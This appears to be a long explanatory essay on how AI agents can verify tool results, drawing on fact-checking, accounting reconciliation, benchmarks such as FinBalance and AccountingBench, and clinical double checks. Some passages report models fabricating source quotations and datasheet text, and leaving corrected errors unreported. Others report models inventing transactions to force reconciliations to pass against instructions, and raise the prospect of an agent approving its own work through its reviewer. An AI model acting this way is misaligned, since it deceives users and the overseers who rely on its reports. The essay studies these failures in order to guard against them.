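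For the 11 commercial models, 94% to 100% of links worked, and 81% to 96% of the pages were on topic. But the pages supported the facts in only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of cases. The three open models produced cited reports for only 17% to 40% of questions, and the pages cited by one of them supported the facts in 24% of cases.

A sentence failed if the linked page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left it uncertain, so the failures aren't all false statements. Some failures may come from the method. If a passage had one link at the end, the program applied that link to every uncited sentence before it, though the link may have been intended for only the last one. The language-model judge may also have made mistakes, though the researchers checked 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand. Every model's success rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests that each was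 tested on 30 questions rather than the stated 130.

Even so, these problems can't easily explain why so many more links work than lead to pages that support the claim. A working link to a page on the right topic looks like evidence before anyone has read the page, as did the references that impressed the historians in Wineburg and McGrew's study.

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models. The table gives the share of citations that supported the text.

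| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall between 2 and 150 calls was 42 percentage points, while at least 92% of links still worked and led to pages on the right topic. Onweller and colleagues think the models had too much information to combine accurately. Longer searches may also lead to reports with more detailed statements, which are harder to support. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations. In either case, an agent that has searched for a long time has more reason to reopen its sources one at a time before it finishes.

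### Reopening the source

Reopening a source can help only if the agent does it and then uses what it finds. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, do both. They gave each model the record of a partly completed e-commerce task and had it finish the task. The record ended with a correct value, a wrong value with no sign of error, or an explicit failure. The tool that had produced this result was working again, so the model could call it to get reliable information.

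Models completed 72% to 83% of tasks when the value was correct, but only 28% to 40% when it was silently wrong. They identified the problem and acted on it in 21% to 34% of the silent-error runs. In those runs, they completed 65.5% of tasks if they called the original tool again and 38.7% if they didn't. Calling it again probably helped, although models may have been more likely to do so when the error was easy to fix.

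Agents that found good evidence didn't always stick to it in their final answers. One recovered the correct timestamps for a series of comments, then redefined the period it was examining and chose the wrong comment. Others used the corrected information but added claims that weren't in it.

A checker at *Time* asked the management consultant Peter Drucker what kind of dog he had, and he described his lame, half-blind beagle as a "hunting dog". The checker recorded this correctly, but the writer then turned the dog into a "ferocious German Shepherd", according to CJR. Since errors can enter after the source is consulted, an agent also needs to compare its final wording with the source.

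Zhang and colleagues gave three models a general instruction to treat every tool result as potentially unreliable and to consider, before using it, whether it needed checking. The models noticed more errors and called the original tool more often, but completed only slightly more tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed more errors without completing any more tasks.

### A faithful quotation from the wrong document

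A statement can match its source exactly and still be wrong if the source is the wrong document, just as a ledger entry can cite the wrong invoice. Ye and Lin (2026) tested this in *Fidelity Is Not Enough* with datasheets, in which manufacturers list the properties of electronic components. An agent had to find values such as a sensor's operating temperature or maximum supply current. In 50 runs, half with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and half with GPT-5.1, every call to the document tools succeeded but returned text from a decoy, the datasheet of a motor driver.

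The agents correctly declined to answer in 44 of the 50 runs. In the other six, they gave wrong answers that accurately reflected the motor driver's datasheet. In one run, Claude copied a row from that datasheet word for word to support its answer about a light sensor's operating temperature.

A program that compared that row with the text the tool returned would have found a perfect match. Ye and Lin instead searched for the agents' quotations in the datasheet the agents were supposed to read. The agents had stored a quotation in 11 runs, including five in which they declined to answer, and none of the 11 quotations appeared in the correct datasheet. This check flags all six wrong answers, but it requires a separate copy of the correct document.

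Another weakness of exact matching is that it would reject a paraphrase of the right document as well as a paraphrase of the decoy, which four of the six answers came with. An agent can reduce the risk of relying on the wrong document by confirming the document's identity before reading its contents. For example, it can check the part number on a datasheet's title page, or the account and dates covered by a list of payments.

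A correct value doesn't show that the agent read anything, either. When Ye and Lin removed all the document tools, Claude still answered 17 of 25 questions and got seven right, probably because its training data included public datasheets. It invented a supporting quotation for each of the seven, which a check of the values alone would have missed.

Ye and Lin work at the chip maker Infineon, whose engineers use a similar extraction service. In three audited runs, the service couldn't find 17 of its 84 extracted values in the source documents. It gave no warning because its designers had set it to warn only when the search itself failed with an error. A checker who can't confirm a fact leaves it without a check mark, and an agent's report needs an equally visible label, such as "not found in the source".

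### When one reporter is the only source

Checking can also fail because the checkers have nothing to compare a statement with. The German news magazine *Der Spiegel* had a checking department of about 60 people, but in December 2018 it disclosed that Claas Relotius, one of its prize-winning reporters, had invented scenes, quotations and people over several years.

Juan Moreno became suspicious of his colleague Relotius while they were working on an article about the border between Mexico and the United States. Moreno found two men whom Relotius had quoted at length, and both said they had never met Relotius.

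The department could check a town's population or an election date against documents. Its checkers didn't usually call the people a reporter had quoted, so for a private conversation they relied on Relotius's account. Accurate background details may have made the invented scenes more convincing, but they didn't show that the scenes had happened.

Some of the inventions did have a second source. In a 2017 article about Fergus Falls, Minnesota, Relotius wrote that the city administrator had never seen the ocean and that the local cinema was still showing *American Sniper*, about two years after its release. Two residents later published a list of his errors. The administrator had been to the ocean, and the cinema had shown the film for about a month in 2015. Phone calls to the administrator and the cinema would have exposed both claims, but checkers have nobody to call about a conversation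 with an invented person.

The agent depends on its payments tool in the same way when it reads that €1,200 went to supplier B. It can confirm that supplier B is a real business and that the payment has a valid date and reference number, but none of this shows who received the money. Calling the tool again would be like asking Relotius to repeat his story. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the tool worked on the second call, but they note that retrying doesn't help when a fault persists. The agent then needs an independent source, a different tool or a person.

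The bank export doesn't help with this entry because it gives only balances and total receipts, without naming suppliers. Supplier B's own records would help. The agent should ask how much supplier B received from the company in March, rather than whether it received €1,200. If the agent can't contact suppliers, it can ask the user to do so, or write that the subtotals for individual suppliers come from the payments tool alone.

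The list of sources from the second step makes this dependence easy to see. Before it finishes, the agent can group its statements by origin and look for important ones that all rest on a single tool. Whether a figure is important enough to justify calling a supplier depends on how the company will use the report.

### Keeping the record and stating corrections

Rolzhausen's margin notes are useful because she writes them while consulting the sources. An agent's citations don't guarantee that it consulted its sources. Ye and Lin began their study after a model returned the right value for every claim in a test without opening a datasheet. A setting meant to keep the model's answers in a fixed format had blocked it from calling tools, and the model made up the source text. They discovered this only by reading a log of its tool calls.

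The harness should write the basic record, since the model can invent an account of its own work. For each tool call, the harness can save the request, the result and the time. The agent then adds the statement it checked, the passage it relied on and the outcome. A person can compare the agent's entries with the harness's record to see whether the agent opened the source it cites.

The record should also include errors the agent corrected. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, suggests that agents often leave these out. The researchers took successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. In each, they replaced one tool result that the answer depended on with a false one, then let the agent continue with working tools. They did this in 3,175 runs, using three models and six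 kinds of false result.

The agents still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the runs the researchers judged. In 54.8%, they did so without acknowledging that earlier evidence had been wrong. If both percentages are of the same set of runs, the agents didn't acknowledge the error in about 63% of their successful runs. They often noticed when evidence was missing or plainly irrelevant, but usually missed false evidence that was well written. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of cases, depending on the condition, compared with 71% to 78% for Llama 3.3 70B.

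These recovery rates are much higher than those Zhang and colleagues reported, probably because the tasks differ. The agents had already solved each HotpotQA question once, and the models may remember many of the Wikipedia facts. Zhang and colleagues designed their tasks to depend on the altered business value. Later evidence also affects recovery. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that a small Qwen model did worse on HotpotQA with persistently misleading evidence than with none, but regained much of the loss when later calls returned good evidence.

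An agent that says nothing about an error may have found and corrected it, or it may have answered from memory without noticing it. The final answer is the same in both cases, so a user who sees only that answer can't tell whether the agent would catch the next error.

Editors want to know about an error even when it is fixed before publication. If a writer misread a report, the checker looks for other sentences based on the same misreading. If a source gave a false date, the editor may want to recheck the source's other claims. If an error reaches readers, the publication prints a correction, because people may already have repeated it or acted on it.

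If a company's payments tool gives a wrong amount and an agent uses the right one without reporting the error, the company will keep using the faulty tool, and the wrong amount may remain in a subtotal the agent calculated earlier. The agent should record the old value, the new value and the evidence for the change, then look for anything else in the draft that used the old value.

The user doesn't need to read about every mistake the agent fixed, just as a magazine doesn't print its fact-checker's notes. But the agent should tell them about a correction if they have already seen the wrong information or if the tool may still be faulty. If the company had received the draft that called supplier A certified, the agent would need to state in the new version that it had corrected that description, and why.

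## How double entry and reconciliation expose errors

A fact checker starts from the statements in a draft and looks for their sources, so this method can't find a payment that both the draft and its source leave out. Accountants look for such gaps in two ways. Double entry checks that the books are internally consistent by recording every transaction as equal debits and credits, which must balance. Reconciliation compares the books with a separately kept record. The two methods catch different errors that would otherwise go unnoticed.

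### Debits, credits and the trial balance

An account is a running record of one thing, such as the money in the bank, the debt to a supplier or the year's spending on repairs. Each account has two sides, with debits entered on the left and credits on the right. Debits increase what a business owns and what it spends. Credits increase what it owes, what it earns and what its owners have put in.

These rules follow from the accounting equation:

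assets = liabilities + equity

Assets are what the business owns, liabilities are what it owes, and equity is what remains for the owners, so assets equal liabilities plus equity. Income raises equity and expenses lower it. Anyone who changes one term in the equation has to make a second change to keep the two sides equal.

Suppose the owners of a new company put €5,000 in its bank account. The company then receives an €800 bill for repairs. The bookkeeper debits the repairs account and credits the repair firm's account by €800, because the company has incurred the expense but not yet paid it. When the company pays €300 of the bill, the bookkeeper debits the repair firm's account and credits the bank account by €300. The trial balance lists the balance of every account and adds up the debit and credit columns.

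| Account | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | €4,700 | |
| Repairs | €800 | |
| Owed to the repair firm | | €500 |
| Owners' capital | | €5,000 |
| Total | €5,500 | €5,500 |

If total debits and total credits differ, the books contain an error, and the size of the gap can help find it. An amount missing from one side leaves a gap of that amount, and an amount on the wrong side leaves a gap of twice as much. Swapping two neighboring digits leaves a gap divisible by nine, since (10a + b) − (10b + a) = 9(a − b). A bookkeeper who writes €540 on one side and €450 on the other will have a gap of €90.

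Accounting software has made this check much less useful. The user types an amount once and the program writes it to both sides, so the sides agree even if the amount is wrong. Likewise, two figures that an agent derives from one tool result can agree even if that result is wrong. In the supplier example, the subtotals for each supplier add up to exactly €84,000 only because the agent calculated them from the same list of 100 payments as the total.

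Double entry is more useful to an agent that can observe both ends of a transaction separately. If the agent moves 40 files from one server to another, it can list which files have left the first and which have arrived on the second. A success message does not show which files are on either server.

### Errors that leave the books balanced

Accounting textbooks list six kinds of error that a trial balance can't reveal. Each has a counterpart among silent faults.

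| Error | In the books | In a tool result |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The bookkeeper never records a bill | The tool returns the first page of a list as if it were the whole list |
| Commission (wrong party's account) | The bookkeeper records a payment to one supplier under another | The tool attaches the right amount to the wrong name |
| Principle (wrong type of account) | The bookkeeper records a repair as new equipment | The tool labels a loan repayment as a supplier payment |
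| Original entry (wrong amount) | The bookkeeper enters a €540 bill as €450 on both sides | The tool returns a wrong number, and every later calculation uses it |
| Reversal | The bookkeeper swaps the debit and the credit | The tool drops a minus sign, so a refund looks like a payment |
| Compensating errors | One expense is €100 too high and another €100 too low | The tool repeats one €900 payment and drops another |

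The missing payments in the supplier example are an error of omission, and the €1,200 under supplier B is an error of commission. If a bookkeeper copied the tool's 100 payments into a ledger, every entry would balance, so the ledger would too.

An outside record can expose most of these errors, but it may not help with an error of principle. The bank can confirm that a company paid a roofer, but not whether replacing half a roof counts as a repair or an improvement. Accountants have rules for this, but applying them takes judgment.

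### Comparing the books with the bank

In a bank reconciliation, an accountant compares the company's record of its bank account with the bank's statement for the same date. The two balances often differ even when nobody has made a mistake, because each side learns of some transactions before the other. The accountant therefore adjusts the bank's balance for deposits and payments that haven't reached the bank, and adjusts the company's balance for items that only the bank has recorded. The adjusted balances should be equal.

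Suppose the bank's statement shows €9,600 at the end of March and the company's books show €9,180. The company recorded a €450 payment on March 31 that won't leave the bank until April 1. The bank has also charged a €30 fee that the company hasn't recorded. Subtracting the payment from the bank's balance gives €9,150, and so does subtracting the fee from the company's balance. The accountant records the fee and checks in April that the €450 left the account.

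The tolerance applies only to the unexplained part of the difference. The €420 gap is acceptable here because two specific items account for all of it, but an unexplained €5 gap could result from a large missing payment and a large missing receipt that nearly cancel out. Accountants therefore match individual transactions where they can, rather than comparing only the balances. Many companies do write off trivial gaps, and the limit they choose depends on materiality, the auditor's threshold above which an error could change a reader's decision.

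In the supplier example, the balances in the bank export are enough to calculate how much money left the account in March:

€250,000 + €15,000 − €161,500 = €103,500

All of this money went to suppliers, so the payments tool's total of €84,000 is €19,500 short.

The agent can't tell from the gap how many payments are missing or who received them, so it should go back to the tool and look for further pages, or ask for a bank statement that lists each transaction. Meanwhile, it can correct the most important number in its draft by writing that the company paid suppliers €103,500 in March according to the bank balances, that the payments tool accounts for only €84,000 of this, and that the subtotals are incomplete. The extra queries in the experiment by Dip and colleagues could show only that a count was wrong, whereas the bank export also supplies the right total.

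If the export left out a €5,000 receipt, the agent would calculate €5,000 too little in payments. In an ordinary company, wages, taxes and bank fees would also leave the account, and a payment that the tool dated February might reach the bank in March. The agent would have to subtract or explain all of these before treating any remaining difference as missing supplier payments. The two records must also come from separate sources. If someone had built the export from the payments tool's data, the totals would agree even if that data were wrong.

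### Matching an order, a receipt and an invoice

Unlike a bank reconciliation, which normally happens after the money has gone, a three-way match happens before a company pays for goods. A clerk compares the purchase order, which lists what the company ordered and at what price, with the goods receipt, which records what arrived, and the supplier's invoice, which shows what the supplier is charging. The items, quantities and prices must agree within limits the company has set.

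For example, a company orders 50 safety harnesses at €40 each, but only 45 arrive. The supplier sends an invoice for all 50, or €2,000. The invoice matches the order, so a clerk who compared only those two documents would pay it. A clerk who also checks the goods receipt sees that 45 harnesses arrived and that the company should pay €1,800. The clerk then either holds the invoice or pays the smaller amount and asks the supplier to correct the invoice.

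The match works because people with different jobs produce the documents, and warehouse staff can count boxes without seeing the invoice. Some companies also hide the ordered quantity from them, so they have to count the goods instead of copying the expected number.

Many agent actions leave three similar records: the user's request, the tool's confirmation, and the state of the system afterwards. Suppose a user asks for a hotel room for two nights. The booking tool confirms two nights, but the hotel's system contains a booking for one. The request and the confirmation match, so the agent has to look up the dates of the booking in a separate call to find the error.

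A three-way match compares an invoice with the purchase order and the receipt, but it doesn't show whether anyone needed the goods. The same invoice can also pass twice unless the clerk marks the order and receipt as used. Agents likewise risk paying twice when a payment call times out, because the payment may have gone through before the connection failed. A second attempt would match the user's request just as well as the first, so the agent should look for an existing payment before it tries again.

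### Asking the other party

Auditors examine a company's accounts on behalf of investors and other readers, and they have written rules about which evidence to prefer. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets these rules for audits of listed companies. Under its standard *AS 1105*, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence only from inside it. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is generally more reliable than evidence that comes through someone else, and original documents are more reliable than copies.

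The standard also states that more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality, so an agent learns little by calling a faulty payments tool again. When auditors use information the company produced, they must test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over it.

The direction of a test also determines which errors it can find. An auditor looking for recorded payments that never happened picks entries in the books and looks for outside evidence of each one. To find payments missing from the books, the auditor starts with outside evidence and checks that each item was recorded. The magazine procedure covers only the first direction.

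The company downloaded the bank export and passed it to the agent, so the export is less direct evidence than it appears. The PCAOB requires auditors to find out where a company got such electronic information and how it handled it. They must then test whether the company changed the information, or test the controls that should prevent changes. This requirement is new and covers fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). An agent could reduce the risk that the company changed the data by reading the balances from the bank's website, if the company gave it access.

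In external confirmation under the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, the auditor sends a request directly to a customer, bank or supplier and receives a written reply, without the company handling either. Auditors must choose someone who knows the information and consider whether that person has a reason to mislead them. They should be suspicious if the reply comes from an address other than the one they sent the request to, or doesn't show who wrote it. An oral answer alone does not count as a response.

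A positive confirmation request asks for a reply in every case, while a negative request asks for one only if the recipient disagrees. Silence after a negative request could mean that the recipient agrees or that nobody read the letter. The PCAOB doesn't accept negative requests as sufficient on their own. An agent relies on similar evidence when it assumes a call worked because no error came back.

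Positive requests can state the amount and ask whether it is right, or leave it blank for the recipient to fill in. The PCAOB notes that blank forms may give more reliable evidence but may bring fewer replies, because they take more work. The agent's open question to supplier B about its March receipts is a blank request.

The agent needs this kind of evidence for the €1,200 entry, which it can't check against the bank balances. Even if the agent retrieved every missing payment and its list totaled €103,500, supplier B's subtotal would still be €1,200 too high and supplier A's €1,200 too low.

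A supplier statement lists the invoices a supplier has issued to a customer and the payments it has received. The €1,200 is missing from supplier B's statement, which shows the agent that the entry is wrong, and it appears on supplier A's, which shows where the money went. If the company's accounts have the same mistake, they still show €1,200 owed to supplier A, who could accept a second payment without saying anything. Supplier B has more reason to complain, because the company thinks it has already paid B. The agent therefore shouldn't wait for suppliers to report errors, and it should ask supplier A for a full statement even if supplier A's entries look normal.

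When two sources conflict, auditors have to resolve the difference and consider what it means for the rest of the audit. An agent that finds one payment under the wrong supplier's name has reason to check other payments to both suppliers, because the tool may be confusing their account numbers. If a supplier doesn't reply, auditors follow up and then look for other evidence. An agent could ask for the bank's payment confirmation, which should name the account that received the money.

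### FinBalance: models as bookkeepers

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can turn a company's paperwork into accounts. Six models received bundles of documents from invented businesses in eight industries. Each bundle covered a month, a quarter or a year, and could include invoices, bank statements, contracts and tax certificates, as well as documents that required no entry. The model had to write the debits and credits for each transaction, cite the documents behind them, and then report the balance sheet, which lists the company's assets, liabilities and equity.

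A program generated the bundles from scenarios and accounting rules that people had written, and calculated the right answers with its own ledger. Of the 710 bundles, 480 were consistent. The other 230 contained a deliberate contradiction, such as a customer invoice that charged no sales tax based on an expired exemption certificate. There were 23 types of contradiction, and the model was supposed to name the type and leave the accounts empty. A certified accountant reviewed a smaller set of 143 bundles and rejected none.

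The researchers scored the accounts for the consistent bundles in two ways. They checked the balance sheet the model reported, and they checked the one the ledger program produced from the model's entries. Either way, the balance sheet had to match the correct answer to the cent.

| Model | Reported balance sheet correct | Balance sheet calculated from its entries correct | Number of entries, as a share of the expected number |
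|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | 91% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 94% |

No model reported the right balance sheet in even half of the bundles. Four did far better when the ledger program added up their entries, so they had often written sound entries and then combined them wrongly. Grok-4.3's scores differ little between the two columns, but it wrote only 40% as many entries as the task required. Its balance sheet agreed fairly well with its entries, but both were incomplete, as in any books with omissions.

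The score for the entries also ignores citations, which were poor. In the smaller set, Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries where it had the right accounts and amount. A stronger instruction about citations lowered this figure by 1.4 points, while removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26.4 points. The model apparently followed the instruction to cite evidence but had trouble choosing the right documents.

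Prompts that guided Gemini through the work or told it to check its answer changed the accuracy of its reported balance sheets by at most 2.5 points. Tumpati and colleagues then had the ledger program calculate the balance sheet that followed from a model's entries and compare it with the one the model had reported. If they differed, the program returned the gap in each section. It might show, for instance, that the model had reported current assets of $48,500 when its entries implied $51,300. The message contained nothing from the answer key, and the model had one chance to revise.

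On the smaller set, this feedback raised the accuracy of reported balance sheets by 30 to 33 points for Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3 235B. A second attempt without feedback wouldn't have done as much. In 45 cases, Gemini had written entries that led to the right balance sheet but reported a wrong one. Generating three new answers and using the ledger to choose among them fixed 28.9% of these cases, while one revision with feedback fixed 84.4%.

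In the self-check, the model had to find addition mistakes by adding again, whereas the feedback came from a program that adds correctly. A designer could get much of the same benefit by having the program write the balance sheet from the start. For Gemini, that would raise accuracy on the full set from 23.5% to 54.8% without a second answer from the model, though neither method corrects a wrong entry.

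These models aren't the strongest available, and GPT-5 ran with low reasoning effort. The invented documents were also cleaner than a real company's, with no handwriting or missing pages. Gemini's reported balance sheets were correct in 95% of the bundles with the easiest accounting and 2% of those with the hardest.

### When agreement becomes the goal

The feedback that improved the balance sheets made the models worse at identifying contradictory documents. Correct identifications fell by 13 percentage points for Gemini, 17 for Qwen and 52 for Claude Haiku. The smaller set had only 23 contradictory bundles, so the models lost about three, four and twelve bundles respectively. Gemini's loss could be chance, but it grew to 21.7 points after a second round of feedback, which is statistically significant. The second round raised Gemini's gain in balance-sheet accuracy only from 32.5 to 35.8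 points.

Tumpati and colleagues explain that the feedback gave a model that hadn't noticed the contradiction a list of gaps to close, instead of prompting it to reconsider whether the documents agreed. This can't fully explain why the models did worse than before, because a model that missed a contradiction in its first answer would have failed that bundle without feedback too. The models must have missed some contradictions that they would otherwise have correctly identified, perhaps because they withdrew correct answers during revision or because the new setup changed their first answers.

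The feedback tested only whether a model's accounts agreed with each other. A model can produce consistent accounts from contradictory documents by ignoring one of them. If an invoice for €500 and a payment notice for €600 refer to the same purchase, the books will balance whichever amount the model records, but the company needs to know that the documents conflict.

An earlier test suggests that models may go further and invent evidence. In 2025, the research team Penrose Labs published AccountingBench, in which models closed a real software company's monthly books over a year of data. Closing the books means recording everything that belongs to the month and reconciling the accounts. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes results showing that, after the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of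 a human accountant's. Later, as errors built up, balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

The models nevertheless kept passing the reconciliation checks. A reader in a discussion copied on frontpage quoted Penrose's explanation that they could pass by inventing transactions or bringing in unrelated ones until the numbers agreed, although the instructions explicitly forbade this. Another reader noticed that a few models gave up instead, and preferred those models for this kind of work.

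Human bookkeepers also add entries just to close a gap, often enough that accountants have a name for such an entry, a "plug". A plug makes a reconciliation worse than useless, because the next person sees a difference of zero and stops looking. In the supplier example, an agent could add one "miscellaneous supplier payment" of €19,500 to match the bank's total exactly, and the company would then have no reason to look for the 24 missing payments.

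AccountingBench covered one company and models from 2025, so it doesn't show how often newer agents add plugs. But any agent has an incentive to add them if it can move on only when two figures agree and it can edit one of them, because editing is the quickest way forward. Telling agents not to do so was evidently a weak safeguard. It is safer to deny the agent permission to change either record while it reconciles them, and to accept an unexplained difference as a finished result.

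### Newer results on accounting tasks

Companies that sell accounting software have published some of the other evidence. In DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* (2026), a version of Grok scored highest, but no model scored above 85%. The remaining errors could include misclassified transactions, entries that don't balance and reconciliations that become less accurate each month. DualEntry has a commercial interest in the conclusion that models need accounting software around them, though it may still be correct.

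Digits, another software company, tested 19 models on 17,792 transactions from more than 100 small businesses. Public Accountant reports that no general-purpose model classified more than 70% of them correctly, while Digits' own system did better. Misclassification matters particularly because the books still balance. If a model records a repair as equipment, for example, it has made an error of principle that neither the trial balance nor a bank reconciliation will reveal.

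Such tools may give better results when people use them as assistants. Public Accountant also describes a study by Stanford and MIT researchers in which accountants using AI bookkeeping software closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner, without a drop in quality. Those accountants could still catch the software's mistakes.

*DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests a narrower skill. It is a benchmark for decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options and give each one a probability. In one of its 13 generated tasks, the model is given a ledger and must identify which entry, if any, fails to reconcile. There are six options, so guessing gives 16.7%. The task's 600 questions are grouped into related cases, in which a small change to the facts changes the right answer. A model gets credit for a group only if it answers every case correctly, so it is hard to score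 well by always giving the same answer.

The combined results for the 13 tasks show why grouping matters. Two models of the same size scored within 2.6 points of each other on established public tests, but one answered 70.1% of the groups correctly and the other 44.2%. Small differences near a limit caused errors, as in a task where a price plus shipping had to be below 500.84 Swedish kronor. The model Perplexity Decider gave "yes" a probability of 86% when the sum was 500.83 and 84% when it was 500.85. GLM-5.3, a general-purpose model, gave 100% and 0%.

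Zhuang and colleagues work at StartLux and included their own models in the comparison, but they had separately written programs verify all the answers to the generated tasks and removed public test questions they found in their own models' training data. The pricing case has a simple solution regardless of who ran the test. An agent should use code to check whether two amounts, such as 500.85 and 500.84, are within a numerical tolerance instead of estimating whether they are close enough.

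### Reconciliation as steps for an agent

The following procedure uses the accountant's comparison while making it harder for the agent to force a match.

1. Before reporting a total or acting on a list that should be complete, find a second record of the same events. Establish who keeps each record and how it reached the agent.
2. Confirm that both records cover the same account, period and currency. Look for contradictions within each one, and report any before trying to match them.
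3. Use code to calculate the difference and match individual items. If one record contains only totals, say so.
4. Explain each unmatched item with evidence that existed before the comparison began, such as a dated payment or a bank fee. Don't add or change an entry to close the gap.
5. Save both figures, the explained items and the remaining difference. If the difference exceeds the limit for the task, report it to the user and hold any action that depends on it.

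The second step comes early because, in FinBalance, a list of gaps seems to have drawn the models' attention away from the documents. Finding contradictions may require knowledge of the subject. Across the six models, 98% of attempts identified a bank statement whose closing balance conflicted with its transactions, but only 23% identified a tax claim that the documents didn't support.

Someone else could follow most of these steps and reach the same result as their author. The fourth is the hardest to write down completely, since "the payment is still on its way" can be true or just a convenient excuse. The agent can make the explanation testable by naming the payment and the date by which it should reach the bank. If the payment hasn't arrived by then, the agent returns the item to the list of unexplained differences.

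## When a second reviewer catches an error

An accountant may accept a convenient explanation for a difference between two records, and a fact checker may misread a source. Many organizations therefore have a second person check important work before it takes effect, a practice called four-eyes review. The *Four Eyes Principle* entry in the Open Risk Manual, an online handbook on risk management, adds that the second person must be independent and competent. It describes the rule as a guard against both honest mistakes and fraud by insiders.

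### Four ways to use a second person

In a four-eyes review, a credit manager might read a loan officer's case for a loan and doubt that the customer can repay. This kind of review can catch misjudgment, but only if the reviewer knows enough to disagree.

Separation of duties divides a transaction among several people so that nobody controls all of it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many American banks, explains the practice in *Internal Routine and Controls*, its manual for bank examiners. A loan officer, for example, should do no more than one of these: make a loan, pay out the money or accept repayments. An officer who invents a borrower then needs a colleague to release the money. The manual also recommends that every employee take two consecutive weeks off, because embezzlers usually have to be present to keep altering the records.

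Banks also use maker-checker approval for payments. Kayhan (2024), a fraud specialist at Citigroup, describes the maker as the person who creates a request and the checker as the one who examines and approves it. The checker may notice a mistyped amount, and a dishonest maker can't send money alone.

In an independent double check, a second nurse works out a drug dose from the prescription before seeing the first nurse's answer, and then they compare answers. If the first nurse asks, "This should be 5 milligrams, right?", the second nurse is primed to agree.

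| Practice | What the second person does | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| Four-eyes review | Examines a proposed action and approves or refuses it | Misjudgment and visible slips |
| Separation of duties | Carries out a different step of the same transaction | Fraud |
| Maker-checker | Approves a request that someone else entered | Data-entry slips and fraud |
| Independent double check | Works out the answer before seeing the first one | Slips |

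These arrangements work only if two people actually take part. The Reserve Bank of India's *Two Tier checking in RTGS Transactions* (2009) reminded banks that maker-checker was mandatory in the country's system for large transfers. The central bank had found cases in which one official committed fraud by using smart cards meant for several officials. An agent that holds its reviewer's login, or starts the reviewer and tells it what to conclude, could similarly approve its own work.

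### Double checks on hospital wards

Hospitals have tested second checkers in randomized trials and on working wards. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) found 13 studies that measured whether double checking reduced errors or how often nurses did it, and rated only three of them good. None measured harm to patients.

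Three of the studies were randomized trials. The largest, published in 1992, covered 129,234 doses on three wards of an Australian rehabilitation unit for older patients. The error rate was 2.12 per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one. Some kinds of error counted only if somebody reported them. Error rates also fell on all three wards during the trial, perhaps because the nurses knew they were in a study.

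In a later trial of 5,238 insulin injections, double checking at first appeared to lower the odds of an error by 28%, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the same nurse giving many injections. They also counted errors from anonymous self-reports in the double-checking group but from medical records in the other group, which probably made double checking look better than it was.

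In the third trial, 43 pairs of nurses treated a simulated patient, and the researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. With a double check, 33% caught the wrong dose, compared with 9% with a single check. For the wrong drug, the rates were 100% and 54%. However, the double-check group was giving insulin and the single-check group a sedative, and nurses may be more careful with insulin however it is checked. In this trial, independent checks caught both errors more often than primed checks did.

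Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say whether double checking reduces errors, which is different from finding that it fails. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organization, agreed that good studies were lacking but argued in a reply, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, that hospitals should still use such checks judiciously.

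Most of the studies didn't record whether the second nurse had worked independently, but *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2020) did. Observers in a children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards and noted how the nurses checked each one. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked a dose then compared it with the patient's record to find errors.

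Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of these (1.0%), a primed check for 3,296 (92.5%), and an incomplete check or none for 231 (6.5%). Errors were about as likely with a double check as without one. The odds ratio was 0.89 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.21), where a value below 1 means fewer errors with double checking, so the results are still consistent with a modest benefit. The study included too few independent checks to show whether they work.

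Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which it was optional, and errors were less likely with those doses (odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.95). A nurse who asks for a second opinion may have a particular doubt, and both nurses may then pay more attention. More careful nurses may also ask more often.

Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. The hospital was spending most of that time on primed checks with no measurable benefit.

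### Signing without checking

A second signature doesn't show what the reviewer checked. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have stopped at the double check, but all of them reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses went over the incorrect step together and didn't notice the mistake. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted errors and hazards, hospital staff performed a median of one of the seven items in the double check, and fewer than half checked the dosage.

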